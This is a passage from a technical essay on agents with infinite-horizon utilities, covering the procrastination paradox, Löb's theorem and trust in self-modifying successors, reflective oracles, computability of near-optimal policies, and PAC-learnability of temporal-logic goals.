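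The restriction also does not settle what utility to assign to histories that end, for instance because the agent is destroyed. We could give a finite history the lowest utility of any of its infinite continuations, which preserves upper semicontinuity. The end of the world would then count as no better than the worst future that could have followed it, although most of us would prefer an end to a future of endless torment.

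### Doing without a maximum

Another reply is to keep the goal but stop asking for the best policy. When the supremum is finite, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest the vague guideline of picking a large number. Pressing on day 100 is epsilon-optimal for epsilon = 0.01, and pressing on day 1,000 is epsilon-optimal for epsilon = 0.001. A policy is epsilon-optimal exactly when the losses from Dubins and Savage's two conditions add up to no more than epsilon. Dubins and Savage had not considered this weaker standard; Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for it. The guideline fails if utility has no ceiling, as when someone chooses a lifespan and utility is proportional to its length. Arntzenius and colleagues say that we can then only rank the options: one year is better than none, two are better than one,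 and so on. The days for drinking the wine can be ranked in the same way.

For bounded utilities I find nothing irrational in this reply, but it works only if the agent settles on a whole plan.

On day 100 and every later day, "press tomorrow" is also within 0.01 of the supremum. An agent that checks each morning only whether its current plan is within 0.01 of the supremum can therefore postpone the press forever.

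This is why Arntzenius and colleagues emphasize binding, the ability to commit irrevocably to future actions. If Eve can bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more, she stays in the Garden with nearly the whole apple. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she has the same reason as before to take another. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so the best advice is to take piece 37, and the same holds for every other adviser. On their view, Eve loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons badly.

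Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence, which assumes that a decision rule is not to blame if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this assumption has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should give it up.

Binding also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin Eve. If she has an independent one in ten million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. In the button example, lapses would help an agent that means to wait forever. If it has a one in ten million chance of pressing by accident each day, it will eventually press with probability 1, usually after millions of days, and its expected utility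 is about 0.999998.

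## The procrastination paradox in agents that trust their successors

If the button works every day, pressing it today is a best policy for the button function and gives utility 1. An agent can still end up with 0 if it reasons badly about what will happen later. In the procrastination paradox, each agent in an endless series leaves the press to a later one because it trusts the later agent's reasoning, so no agent ever presses. This differs from the example with 1 − 1/t, where there was no best policy.

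The paradox comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's note "The Procrastination Paradox". In *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of advanced AI, lists the note among the results of a December 2013 workshop. The agents resemble a person who always plans to do a task later, hence the name.

Trust in successors matters for agents that can rewrite their own code. AIXI assumes that its future choices will maximise expected utility. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that treat their future versions as part of the environment and must prove that those versions will behave well.

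### The argument for waiting

Suppose a different agent acts each day, and each one waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. This rule looks harmless because an agent skips the press only if it has a proof that a later agent will do it.

1. Tuesday's agent follows the same rule, so it will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, utility is 1.
3. If it waits, it has proved that some later agent will press.
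4. Whatever Tuesday's agent proves is true, so some later agent will press, and utility is again 1.
5. Someone will therefore press after Monday, so Monday's agent can wait.

Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. Every agent waits because it has a proof that a later agent will press the button, and so the button is never pressed.

The argument depends on step 4. An agent that doesn't accept this step has no proof of a later press, so it presses and gets utility 1. Distrust helps here but is a handicap elsewhere. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that accepts a proposed action only if there is a proof that it is at least as good as a fallback, such as doing nothing. One proposal might be to replace the agent's code with a slightly better version that checks proposals in the same way. To approve this, the agent has to show that any action the new version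 accepts because of a proof really is at least as good as the fallback, which again requires trusting the successor's proofs.

Löb's theorem limits such trust. It states that a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when φ is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that also uses ZFC, even if the change is obviously safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. In the button problem, the obstacle leads the agent to press the button if pressing is its fallback, so Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination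 paradox".

The problem arises in logics of knowledge and belief as well as in theories of numbers and sets. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves, and it presents two that avoid this.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In an example from *Math for AI safety*, two copies of a program called FairBot each cooperate if they can prove that the other will, and the theorem implies that both cooperate. In the button problem, by contrast, an agent that proves someone will press the button does not press it.

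### Infinite chains of theories

Löb's theorem concerns a theory's claims about its own proofs, so we might try giving each agent a different theory. Suppose agent n uses a theory T_n, which includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Suppose also that T_n proves that T_(n+1) is sound, meaning that everything T_(n+1) proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite chain of consistent theories with this property. But according to a theorem in Yudkowsky's note, if a program can list the axioms of such a chain, every theory in it has only nonstandard models and therefore proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

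We can prove that the theories are unsound by formalizing the argument for waiting. Let S_n be the statement "some agent after agent n presses", and let agent n press unless T_n proves S_n. A standard technique for self-reference makes this circular definition legitimate.

T_n can prove S_n by considering what agent n + 1 does. If agent n + 1 presses, S_n is true. If it waits, then T_(n+1) proves S_(n+1). Since T_n proves that T_(n+1) is sound, S_(n+1) follows, so some agent after n + 1 presses and S_n is true in this case too. Every T_n therefore proves S_n, so every agent waits, which makes every S_n false.

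A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which its axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, while nonstandard models also contain "numbers" larger than all of these. One can prove in T_1 that agent 2 waits by checking the proof that agent 2 relies on, and the same works for any other particular agent. Yet T_1 also proves that some later agent presses. No finite number of these statements contradict each other, because each rules out a press on only one day, so T_1 can still be consistent. In its models, the press happens on a "day" with a nonstandard number. No agent ever reaches that day, and no agent can discover the mistake by finding a contradiction in its theory.

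A simpler kind of chain is inconsistent. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* considers theories in which T_n is Peano arithmetic plus the axioms that everything T_(n+1) proves is true. The definition is circular, but Stiennon shows that all its solutions are equivalent. One solution is a chain in which every theory proves everything, because if T_(n+1) proves everything, these axioms make T_n prove everything too. Every solution is therefore inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain stays consistent because its axioms include an extra condition.

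### Which proofs an agent can safely trust

A chain of sound theories is possible if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of work with Paul Christiano. T_n consists of Peano arithmetic and one further axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent.

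For any particular n, T_n can check the condition mechanically, so it proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because it would then prove that ZFC is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, so is T_0. To prove this, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of T_n then has no effect, so T_n is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, which is consistent. T_(n−1) adds only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, T_(n−2) adds only that T_(n−1) is consistent, and so on back to T_0, which is therefore consistent too. This argument can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves that ZFC and T_0 can't both be inconsistent. If T_0 were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it was, and hence that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

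The later theories are also consistent. If T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n would prove both that T_(n+1) is consistent and that it isn't, so T_n would be inconsistent too, and so on back to T_0. The extra axioms are therefore all true, and the theories are sound.

For some goals, an agent can trust a successor's proofs if it knows only that the successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", in a world that a program can simulate. Suppose a successor proves that the world will never end, but the world ends on day 500. The successor's theory could also verify what happens on day 500, so it would contradict itself. This argument works for "always" goals because they can only fail on a definite day. If "press eventually" fails, no particular day reveals the failure, so a consistent theory can still falsely prove that a press will come later. Fallenstein's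 theories are sound, however, so they don't prove false statements, and agents that use them can't all wait because of such proofs.

*Vingean Reflection*, a report on a MIRI workshop, lists a "consistency waterfall" among the designs that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but it also describes problems that remain. Suppose an agent proves a difficult statement, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can conclude that it once proved the statement, but because of Löb's theorem it can't conclude from this that the statement is true. Agents in a waterfall also trust slightly modified successors but not exact copies, so they want to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code. Another design, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust exact copies, but only about future decisions. If a copy has already worked out what to do in the agent's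 present situation, the agent still can't rely on its answer.

### The paradox with probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. Reflective oracles are used to model agents that reason about themselves and other agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that they let us treat every agent as an ordinary part of the environment, a program with access to the oracle. Given a program M and a threshold p, the oracle O(M, p) returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, possibly at random. This freedom prevents contradictions when M uses the oracle.

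The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the agents with two kinds of program. A_i outputs 1 if agent i presses, and B_i outputs 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. With the oracle defined as above, the equations are

A_i = 1 − O(B_(i+1), 1)

B_i = A_i or B_(i+1).

By the first equation, agent i must press if the probability of a later press is below 1. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent may press or wait.

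B_i can't check all the later agents one by one, because it might never finish. Instead it outputs 1 with the probability that the oracle assigns to "A_i or B_(i+1)". To do so, it asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails, it repeats with a threshold of 3/4 if the answer was yes and 1/4 if it was no, and so on.

Suppose the probability that B_i outputs 1 were below 1. Then the probability that B_(i+1) outputs 1 would also be below 1, since B_i outputs 1 whenever B_(i+1) does. Agent i would then have to press, so B_i would output 1 with probability 1, a contradiction. So for every i, the probability that agent i or a later agent presses is 1.

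But this means that every agent may either press or wait. If the oracle always returns 1 for the agents' question, nobody presses. The equations still hold, because the probability of 1 for B_1 depends only on that for B_2, which depends on that for B_3, and so on forever. Each B_i outputs 1 when its coin first lands heads, although no agent has pressed. An oracle that makes every agent press also satisfies the equations, so they don't determine whether the agents press.

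Reflective oracles grew out of a probabilistic logic that Christiano and others proposed to get around the Löbian obstacle. That logic has the same procrastination problem. Agents that use logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, can also defer forever.

### The missing base case

A comment on the post objects that the argument for waiting is a recursion without a base case. Agent 1 is right if agent 2 is right, agent 2 is right if agent 3 is right, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button. If the chain had to end, the last agent would press it, and the earlier agents would be right to rely on that agent.

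Fallenstein and Soares describe a finite chain of theories. T_0 is ZFC, and each later theory, up to T_7, adds trust in everything the previous one proves. An agent that starts with T_7 can approve a successor that uses T_6, but after seven rewrites the agent has only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. In the button problem, the agents can therefore postpone the press at most seven times.

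The first agent need not fix the number of steps in advance. It could let its successor choose any whole number, say a million, and count down from there. More generally, agents could count down through the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity but allow no endless descent. Logicians have studied theories built up in stages along an ordering, where later theories prove earlier ones consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, all these theories are true if the starting theory is true and the ordering allows no endless descent. If the ordering does allow endless descent, a theory may prove the consistency of a theory that contains it, which makes both inconsistent.

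A countdown guarantees that someone presses the button, but it would eventually leave an agent meant to operate indefinitely unable to approve any successor. A comment on *Vingean Reflection* proposes the weaker requirement that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the necessary checking. The series of agents could then be endless as long as no single decision is passed on forever. The comment suggests that model polymorphism is a step in this direction, but it doesn't prove that a general method exists.

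### Successors that may fail to press

Another reply is that real successors are unreliable, which gives each agent a reason to press. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the next agent never starts and nobody presses afterwards. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, while pressing is worth 1. In the version with reflective oracles, the probability of a later press is below 1, so the agent has to press. The argument holds even if the agent is far too optimistic about what its successors will do.

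Unreliable choices can also get the button pressed. Suppose each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility and α measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Pressing has expected utility 1 and waiting has at most 1, so each agent presses with probability at least 1/2. After ten days, the chance that nobody has pressed is at most 1/1024, even if every agent was falsely certain that a later one would press.

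In this second case waiting loses no utility, because some agent will almost certainly press the button eventually. The agents succeed only because they choose at random when the two options look equally good. An agent that expects utility 1 either way could still replace itself with a perfectly reliable maximiser that breaks ties by waiting. The agent also has to calculate how its successor will choose, which means doing the successor's reasoning itself, so this approach doesn't explain how an agent could trust a successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce.

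### Making late presses count for less

Fallenstein suggested requiring a continuous utility function, so that sufficiently late actions have little effect. We can see why this helps if a first press on day n is worth 0.9^(n−1). Suppose no agent ever presses. On day n, let c_n be the value that the agents assign to carrying on in this way, and let v_n be its true value, both measured so that a press on day n is worth 1. Each day of waiting multiplies value by 0.9, so c_n = 0.9 × c_(n+1) and v_n = 0.9 × v_(n+1). The error therefore satisfies

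c_n − v_n = 0.9 × (c_(n+1) − v_(n+1)).

All values lie between 0 and 1, so the error on day 1 is at most 0.9^k for every k. Since 0.9^k approaches 0 as k grows, the error must be 0. The agents then know that waiting forever is worth nothing, so they press the button.

Without discounting, the factor is 1 instead of 0.9, and an error of 1 can persist forever, as happens with the reflective oracle. A shorter argument works for the discounted button, because waiting is never worth more than 0.9. But the argument about errors also works for other discounted rewards, including ones for which it is sometimes right to wait.

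Fallenstein and Soares combine discounting with a chain of sound theories. Before it trusts a successor's choice, an agent needs to know that the choice is at least as good as the fallback, which is a comparison between two infinite sums. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the following statement for all whole numbers N and M:

(discounted rewards of the choice up to step N) + (all discount factors after step N) ≥ (discounted rewards of the fallback up to step M).

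For each N and M, this is a finite calculation, provided that the expected rewards, the discount factors and their total are computable rational numbers. If the choice is worse than the fallback, the calculation will show this for some N and M. The comparison is therefore like "do not destroy the world", and an agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor's proof. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how this lets an agent approve an unlimited series of rewrites, but they omit some details. The result guarantees only that each choice is at least as good as the fallback, not that the agent acts optimally.

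Discounting also changes the goal. In the discussion of the reflective-oracle version, one participant was unsure whether we should want this for goals such as a civilization that lasts forever.

### Whether finite agents need to worry

Another participant in that discussion doubted that anyone could defer a task infinitely often in real life, and noted that similar paradoxes often arise when agents can wait as long as they want. This participant's best case for the problem was that a person immediately sees, even in the infinite case, that the button has to be pressed now. A formal theory that misses this has not captured how people reason, so, on this argument, we can't yet be confident about AI systems that reason as the theory does. The reply was that we would like AI systems to build successors they trust, but in an endless series where each system trusts the next, they will prove that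 the button gets pressed even if it never does. The doubter agreed but still found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely.

If the agents know that day 10 is the last day, the objection is right. The last agent can't prove that anyone will press later, so it presses, at worst nine days late. But the problem only requires the agents to reason as if there were no last day, even if there is one. If they do, and the machine shuts down without warning after 10,000 days, they will have waited on all 10,000.

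### Self-trust in recent work

Some recent work still requires proofs. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that self-modifying programs should have to supply proofs with their modifications, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs that refer to their own descriptions to study how far a proposed modification can be checked against the original agent.

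Other work studies agents that maximise expected utility and don't need a proof for every action. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They analyse updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Under several assumptions, they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify its own later choices, even if it doesn't know what those choices will be.

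One assumption is that the agent rates its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider it a weakness of the proof. Because the assumption allows overestimates, the theorem by itself does not rule out procrastination. An agent that is falsely certain that it will press the button later expects utility 1 whatever it does today, so it has no reason to change its later self into one that will press it.

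A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this assumption with estimates whose average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The error in any one decision can still be large, because the average is taken over endlessly many decisions.

The theorem by Demski and colleagues also covers only modifications that change a single choice and don't force further modifications. They expect future results can relax this restriction, but not remove it entirely for agents that learn from experience. If a modification leads to an infinite chain of further modifications, the agent won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time, so it can't learn whether the change was good.

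## Computing and learning a nearly best policy

An agent with a computable utility function can get as close as it likes to the best attainable expected utility by planning finitely many steps ahead. A program can calculate the plan if the agent knows its environment, and otherwise the agent can learn one from a limited number of trials.

### Planning in a known environment

Suppose a program can calculate the probability of every percept to any precision, and the agent is willing to lose at most ε of expected utility.

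1. Find a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε/4 of each other. The search over ever longer prefixes described earlier does this.
2. Give each prefix of length H a score, namely the utility of some history that begins with it, such as the one that repeats a fixed step forever.
3. Work backwards. The value of an action is the average value of the prefixes it can lead to, weighted by the percept probabilities. The value of a prefix is the value of its best action.
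4. At each prefix, take the action with the highest value. After step H, do anything.

Each score is wrong by at most ε/4. The chosen plan can therefore look up to ε/4 better than it is, and the best plan up to ε/4 worse, so the agent loses at most ε/2. The other ε/2 allows for rounding errors, which can be as small as necessary because the calculation has finitely many operations.

For example, suppose a lamp is dark at first and is lit each evening with probability 1/2. A first press on day n is worth 2^−n if the lamp was lit the evening before, and a quarter of that if it was dark. Never pressing is worth 0. After six days without a press, the agent can still get at most 2^−7, or about 0.008. For a tolerance of 0.01, it can therefore plan six days and score every prefix without a press as 0.

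We scale values so that pressing today is worth 1 after a lit evening and 1/4 after a dark one. On day 6, waiting is worth 0, so the agent presses even after a dark evening. On day 5, waiting is worth 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 5/16, which is more than 1/4, so the agent waits after a dark evening. The same holds on earlier days. The agent therefore presses after the first lit evening, or on day 6 if there has been none. With no last day, waiting is always worth 1/3, so the best policy never presses after a dark evening. Its expected utility is 1/6, and the six-day plan falls short of this by about 0.00004.

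Leike and Hutter use the same method for discounted rewards. They stop planning at an effective horizon, after which the remaining discount factors add up to less than ε/2 of the current total. They prove that a program can compute an ε-optimal policy if the environment and discount factors are computable. The proof requires the environment's probabilities to add up to 1 at every step, which is not true of AIXI's universal prior. The method is also very slow, since the example already has 4,096 prefixes of length six and each further day multiplies that number by four.

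### A best policy that no program can follow

A computable utility function is continuous, so a best policy exists when there are finitely many actions and percepts, but it may be impossible to compute. Suppose an agent writes a 0 or a 1 each day and observes nothing, so its history is a sequence of digits. We number all programs and run program 1 on input 1, program 2 on input 2, and so on, in parallel. Whenever program k halts with output 0 or 1, we add every prefix of length k that ends in that digit to a list of forbidden prefixes. For example, if program 3 outputs 1, we add 001, 011, 101 and 111.

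Some histories have no forbidden prefix. On each day k, the agent must avoid the digit that program k outputs on input k, and can choose either digit if there is no such output. But none of these histories is computable. If program k computed each digit of such a history from the number of the day, then on input k it would output the digit for day k, and the first k digits would be forbidden.

Let the utility of a history be −2^−n if one of its prefixes is first listed at step n, and 0 if none ever is. This function is computable for the same reason as the earlier one that gives 2^−n for a first press on day n. To compute the utility to within 0.001, a program only has to run the list for nine steps.

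Only the allowed histories have the highest utility, 0, so no program can generate a best history. A program that chooses digits at random, with probabilities it can calculate, can't produce an allowed history with probability 1 either. If it did, we could calculate the overall probability of each digit on each day and pick one whose probability is above 1/3. The digit that program k outputs on day k would have probability 0, so we wouldn't pick it that day. Our picks would then form a computable allowed history, which is impossible.

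Near-optimal histories are easy to find. A program can run the list for ten steps and choose a history that avoids everything on it so far, which guarantees a utility of at least −2^−11. A program that may revise its guesses can even converge to a best history. It starts by guessing 0 for every day and changes the guess for day k to 1 if program k outputs 0, so each guess changes at most once. But the guess for day k may still be wrong when the agent has to act on day k, because program k might halt a million days later.

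Examples of this kind date from the 1950s. According to Brattka, Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether every computable function on the numbers from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum at a computable point. Daniel Lacombe and Ernst Specker independently proved that some functions don't. Specker used Kleene's tree, which has infinite paths but no computable ones. In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that such a tree always has a path that is almost computable, in the sense that the halting problem for programs that can consult the path is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

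Ties between actions are the obstacle. If one action is better than another, a program can calculate both values more and more precisely until the difference shows. If the values are equal, no difference ever shows, and the program can't determine whether more precision would reveal one. Leike and Hutter point out that detecting a tie is hard, even though choosing between tied actions is easy. A programmer could settle a single tie by writing the answer into the program. But in the digit example, there is a tie on every day k for which program k never outputs a digit, and no program can list all these days.

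If the best action is always unique, a program can find it. Canel (2026), in *Bellman's Forest Problem and Computability*, describes a similar contrast for a hiker lost in a forest with a map but no compass, who wants the shortest path that is certain to lead out from any starting point. If a program can compute the minimum length and only one path has that length, a program can also compute the path. But for a certain rectangular forest, a straight line and a curved path are equally short, and Canel leaves open whether forests with several best paths always have a computable one. It is easy to compute a path within any given margin of the minimum, which may be enough for the hiker.

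*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) studies programs that have to solve a whole family of problems. It gives conditions under which approximations converge to the best solution of every problem in the family, but no program can determine when they are close. This is because the best choice can jump even if utilities change smoothly. For example, if one option is worth 0 and the other is worth x, the best choice switches as x passes 0.

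This is a small limitation for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can make its loss arbitrarily small. Not knowing its environment is usually a larger problem.

### Learning in an unknown environment

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the environment has finitely many states, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The learner knows the states and actions but not these probabilities. It can take steps, observe the results and reset the environment to its initial state. After some number of steps, it must output a policy.

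A utility function is PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if some algorithm outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ above 0. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must have at least a 99% chance of producing a policy within 0.05 of the best. The number of steps it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but must have an upper bound that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm isn't given those probabilities and so can't use them to determine when to stop.

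Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous utility function is PAC-learnable. Their proof turns the endless problem into a finite one:

1. Take the horizon H for a tolerance of ε/3.
2. Score each prefix of length H by extending it with one fixed state and action forever and taking the utility of the result. No score is off by more than ε/3.
3. Treat the whole record so far as the state of a new environment. The reward is 0 before step H and equals the score at step H.
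4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps, and ask it for a policy within ε/3 of the best.

The scoring error can count twice, as in planning, and the learning error once, so the total is at most ε. The paper uses a tolerance of ε/2, which is slightly too large for its argument, but the theorem holds with ε/3.

A learner needs far more samples if it treats every record as a separate state. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it needs about S × A × H³/ε² samples in an environment with S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two states, two actions and H = 10, there are about 1.4 million records of up to ten steps. By this formula, replacing the two states with these records multiplies the number of samples by about 700,000. Many goals don't require the whole record. For example, the original states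 are enough for discounted rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

Continuity alone guarantees a limit only on the number of samples, because the proof assumes that the learner can look up exact utilities. If the utility function is also computable, a program can find H and calculate the scores, so Yang and colleagues also obtain a limit on the number of computation steps. The sum over halting programs, for example, is continuous but uncomputable, so its horizon is easy to find, but no program can calculate its scores for every tolerance.

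The theorem settled the question for three published types of goal. The first is a version of the reward machine that Camacho and others studied in 2019. It is a finite automaton that gives rewards depending on what has happened so far. For example, it could give an agent a reward of 1 for reaching a goal only if the agent has not walked through fire. The rewards are discounted, so the utility is computable.

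Bozkurt and others (2020) translate a temporal logic formula into an automaton. The agent receives a reward whenever the automaton enters certain accepting states, and the discount factor depends on the automaton's state. As the discount factors approach 1, the best policy for these rewards becomes best for the original formula. For any fixed factors below 1, the rewards are PAC-learnable.

The third type is the logic of Littman and others, which includes the expiring "eventually" described earlier. A formula may contain several expiring words, and the horizon in the proof depends on how long it takes for all of them to expire at the same step. If two words each expire with probability 10% per step, the chance that both expire at any given step is 1%. For a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is then 459 steps, compared with 44 for a single word.

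*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) applies a similar method to games in which several players act simultaneously. It proves a guarantee for a fixed number of steps and extends the guarantee to endless games by replacing that number with an effective horizon.

### Why "eventually" can't be learned

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing infinite sequences with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Instead of designing rewards, researchers use it to state goals directly, such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the car eventually reaches the goal". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that most goals of this kind are not PAC-learnable.

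Their example has a starting state g, a target h and a trap q, which the agent can't leave. At g, the agent has two actions. One leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and each otherwise leaves the agent at g. The agent doesn't know which action is which. The goal is to reach h eventually. Repeating the right action achieves this with probability 1, however small p is, and repeating the wrong one never does.

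If the learner sees only steps from g back to g, it can only guess which action is right. This happens with probability at least (1 − p)^N in N steps. To succeed with probability 1 − δ whichever action is right, the learner therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps. The table gives this bound for δ = 0.05. It also gives the loss from always taking the wrong action, both for "eventually" and for a discounted version in which reaching h at step n is worth 0.9^(n−1).

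| p | Steps needed | Loss for "eventually" | Loss for the discounted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | About 2.3 million | 1 | 0.00001 |

The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of steps is enough to learn a nearly best policy for "eventually". The discounted version avoids this problem because a transition too rare to observe has little effect on a policy's value.

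In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues prove that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which every history has either satisfied it or failed it for good. For yes/no goals this condition is equivalent to continuity, so continuity is both necessary and sufficient for a temporal-logic formula to be PAC-learnable. To prove necessity, they show that any other formula has a repeating history whose result can still flip after any number of repetitions. They then use that history to label the states of a similar environment so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h.

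They also ran several published algorithms on the example with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more steps to produce a good policy 90% of the time as p got smaller. One was the algorithm of Bozkurt and others, whose rewards are PAC-learnable for fixed discount factors. However, a policy that is nearly best for those rewards may be far from best for the original formula.

A utility function can be PAC-learnable without being continuous. Yang and colleagues' example is the function mentioned earlier that gives 0 only to the sequence abaabaaab… A policy that depends only on the current state has zero probability of producing this sequence, so its expected utility is 1. An algorithm can output any policy of this kind without taking samples, so the function is PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues argue that every policy has expected utility 1, which isn't quite right because their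 definition allows policies with memory, and such a policy could be designed to produce the sequence. They know of no similar goal in the literature and conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, goals already known to be PAC-learnable.

The theorem also relies on the agent maximising an average. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study discounted-reward agents that replace the average at each step with a measure of risk, defined by a function that scores gains and losses. They prove that the resulting goal is PAC-learnable if and only if this function is finite for every gain and loss. One excluded measure values an option by its worst possible outcome. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster then counts as much as certain disaster, and no fixed number of samples can rule out such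 a chance.

### Guarantees for endless goals

A learner can do better if it knows something about the environment, such as that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001. If it then tries an action 4,603 times without seeing a particular transition, it can conclude that the transition is impossible, with at most a 1% chance of error. Ashok and others used such a lower bound in 2019 to obtain PAC guarantees for reaching a target.

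*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the usual method when the learner knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The learner counts transitions, derives an interval for each probability and calculates lower and upper bounds on the best attainable value. Without enough knowledge, the learner can still bound how far its policy is from the best, but for a yes/no goal that bound may be 1, which is the largest possible gap and so guarantees nothing.

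Even without such knowledge, a learner can find the best policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works in stages. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2^−k. If the assumption is true, the stage finds a policy within 2^−k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 2^−k. The assumption is true from some stage on. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. Once 2^−k is smaller than this gap, any of these policies within 2^−k of the best must be exactly best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

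After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only best policies. But nobody can calculate that stage in advance, because it depends on the unknown probabilities. This resembles limit computability, where a program's guesses converge but nobody can tell when they are close. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the result extends to all goals in linear temporal logic, because known methods convert these into goals of reaching a target. An earlier algorithm by Le and others (2024) guarantees that the value of its policies converges to the best value, but not that the policies ever become exactly best.

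Checking a given policy is no easier. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study how to certify that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. Their certificate assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step outside the target. The expected number of steps to the target can serve as this number, since it falls by exactly 1 on average. They prove that, without further knowledge, no fixed number of samples is enough to learn such a certificate or check a proposed one, because a policy's only way forward may be a transition so rare that it never appears in the samples. With a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, a learner can again produce a correct certificate with high probability.

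Another approach restricts the environment so that no mistake is permanent. Kazemi, Perez and Somenzi (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Reaching a target is then easy, because an agent that acts at random will eventually visit every state with probability 1. For harder goals, such as getting a pendulum upright and then keeping it there forever, their method translates the goal into long-run average rewards, which the agent can learn to maximise in a single endless run without resets.

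## Utility that can be approximated only from below

A weaker requirement than computability would admit the button function. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* mentions one reason for wanting utility to be computable, which is that the agent has to be able to use it. But an agent never has a complete history to evaluate. It uses the utility function to work out expected utilities, and approximating utility from below might be enough for that.

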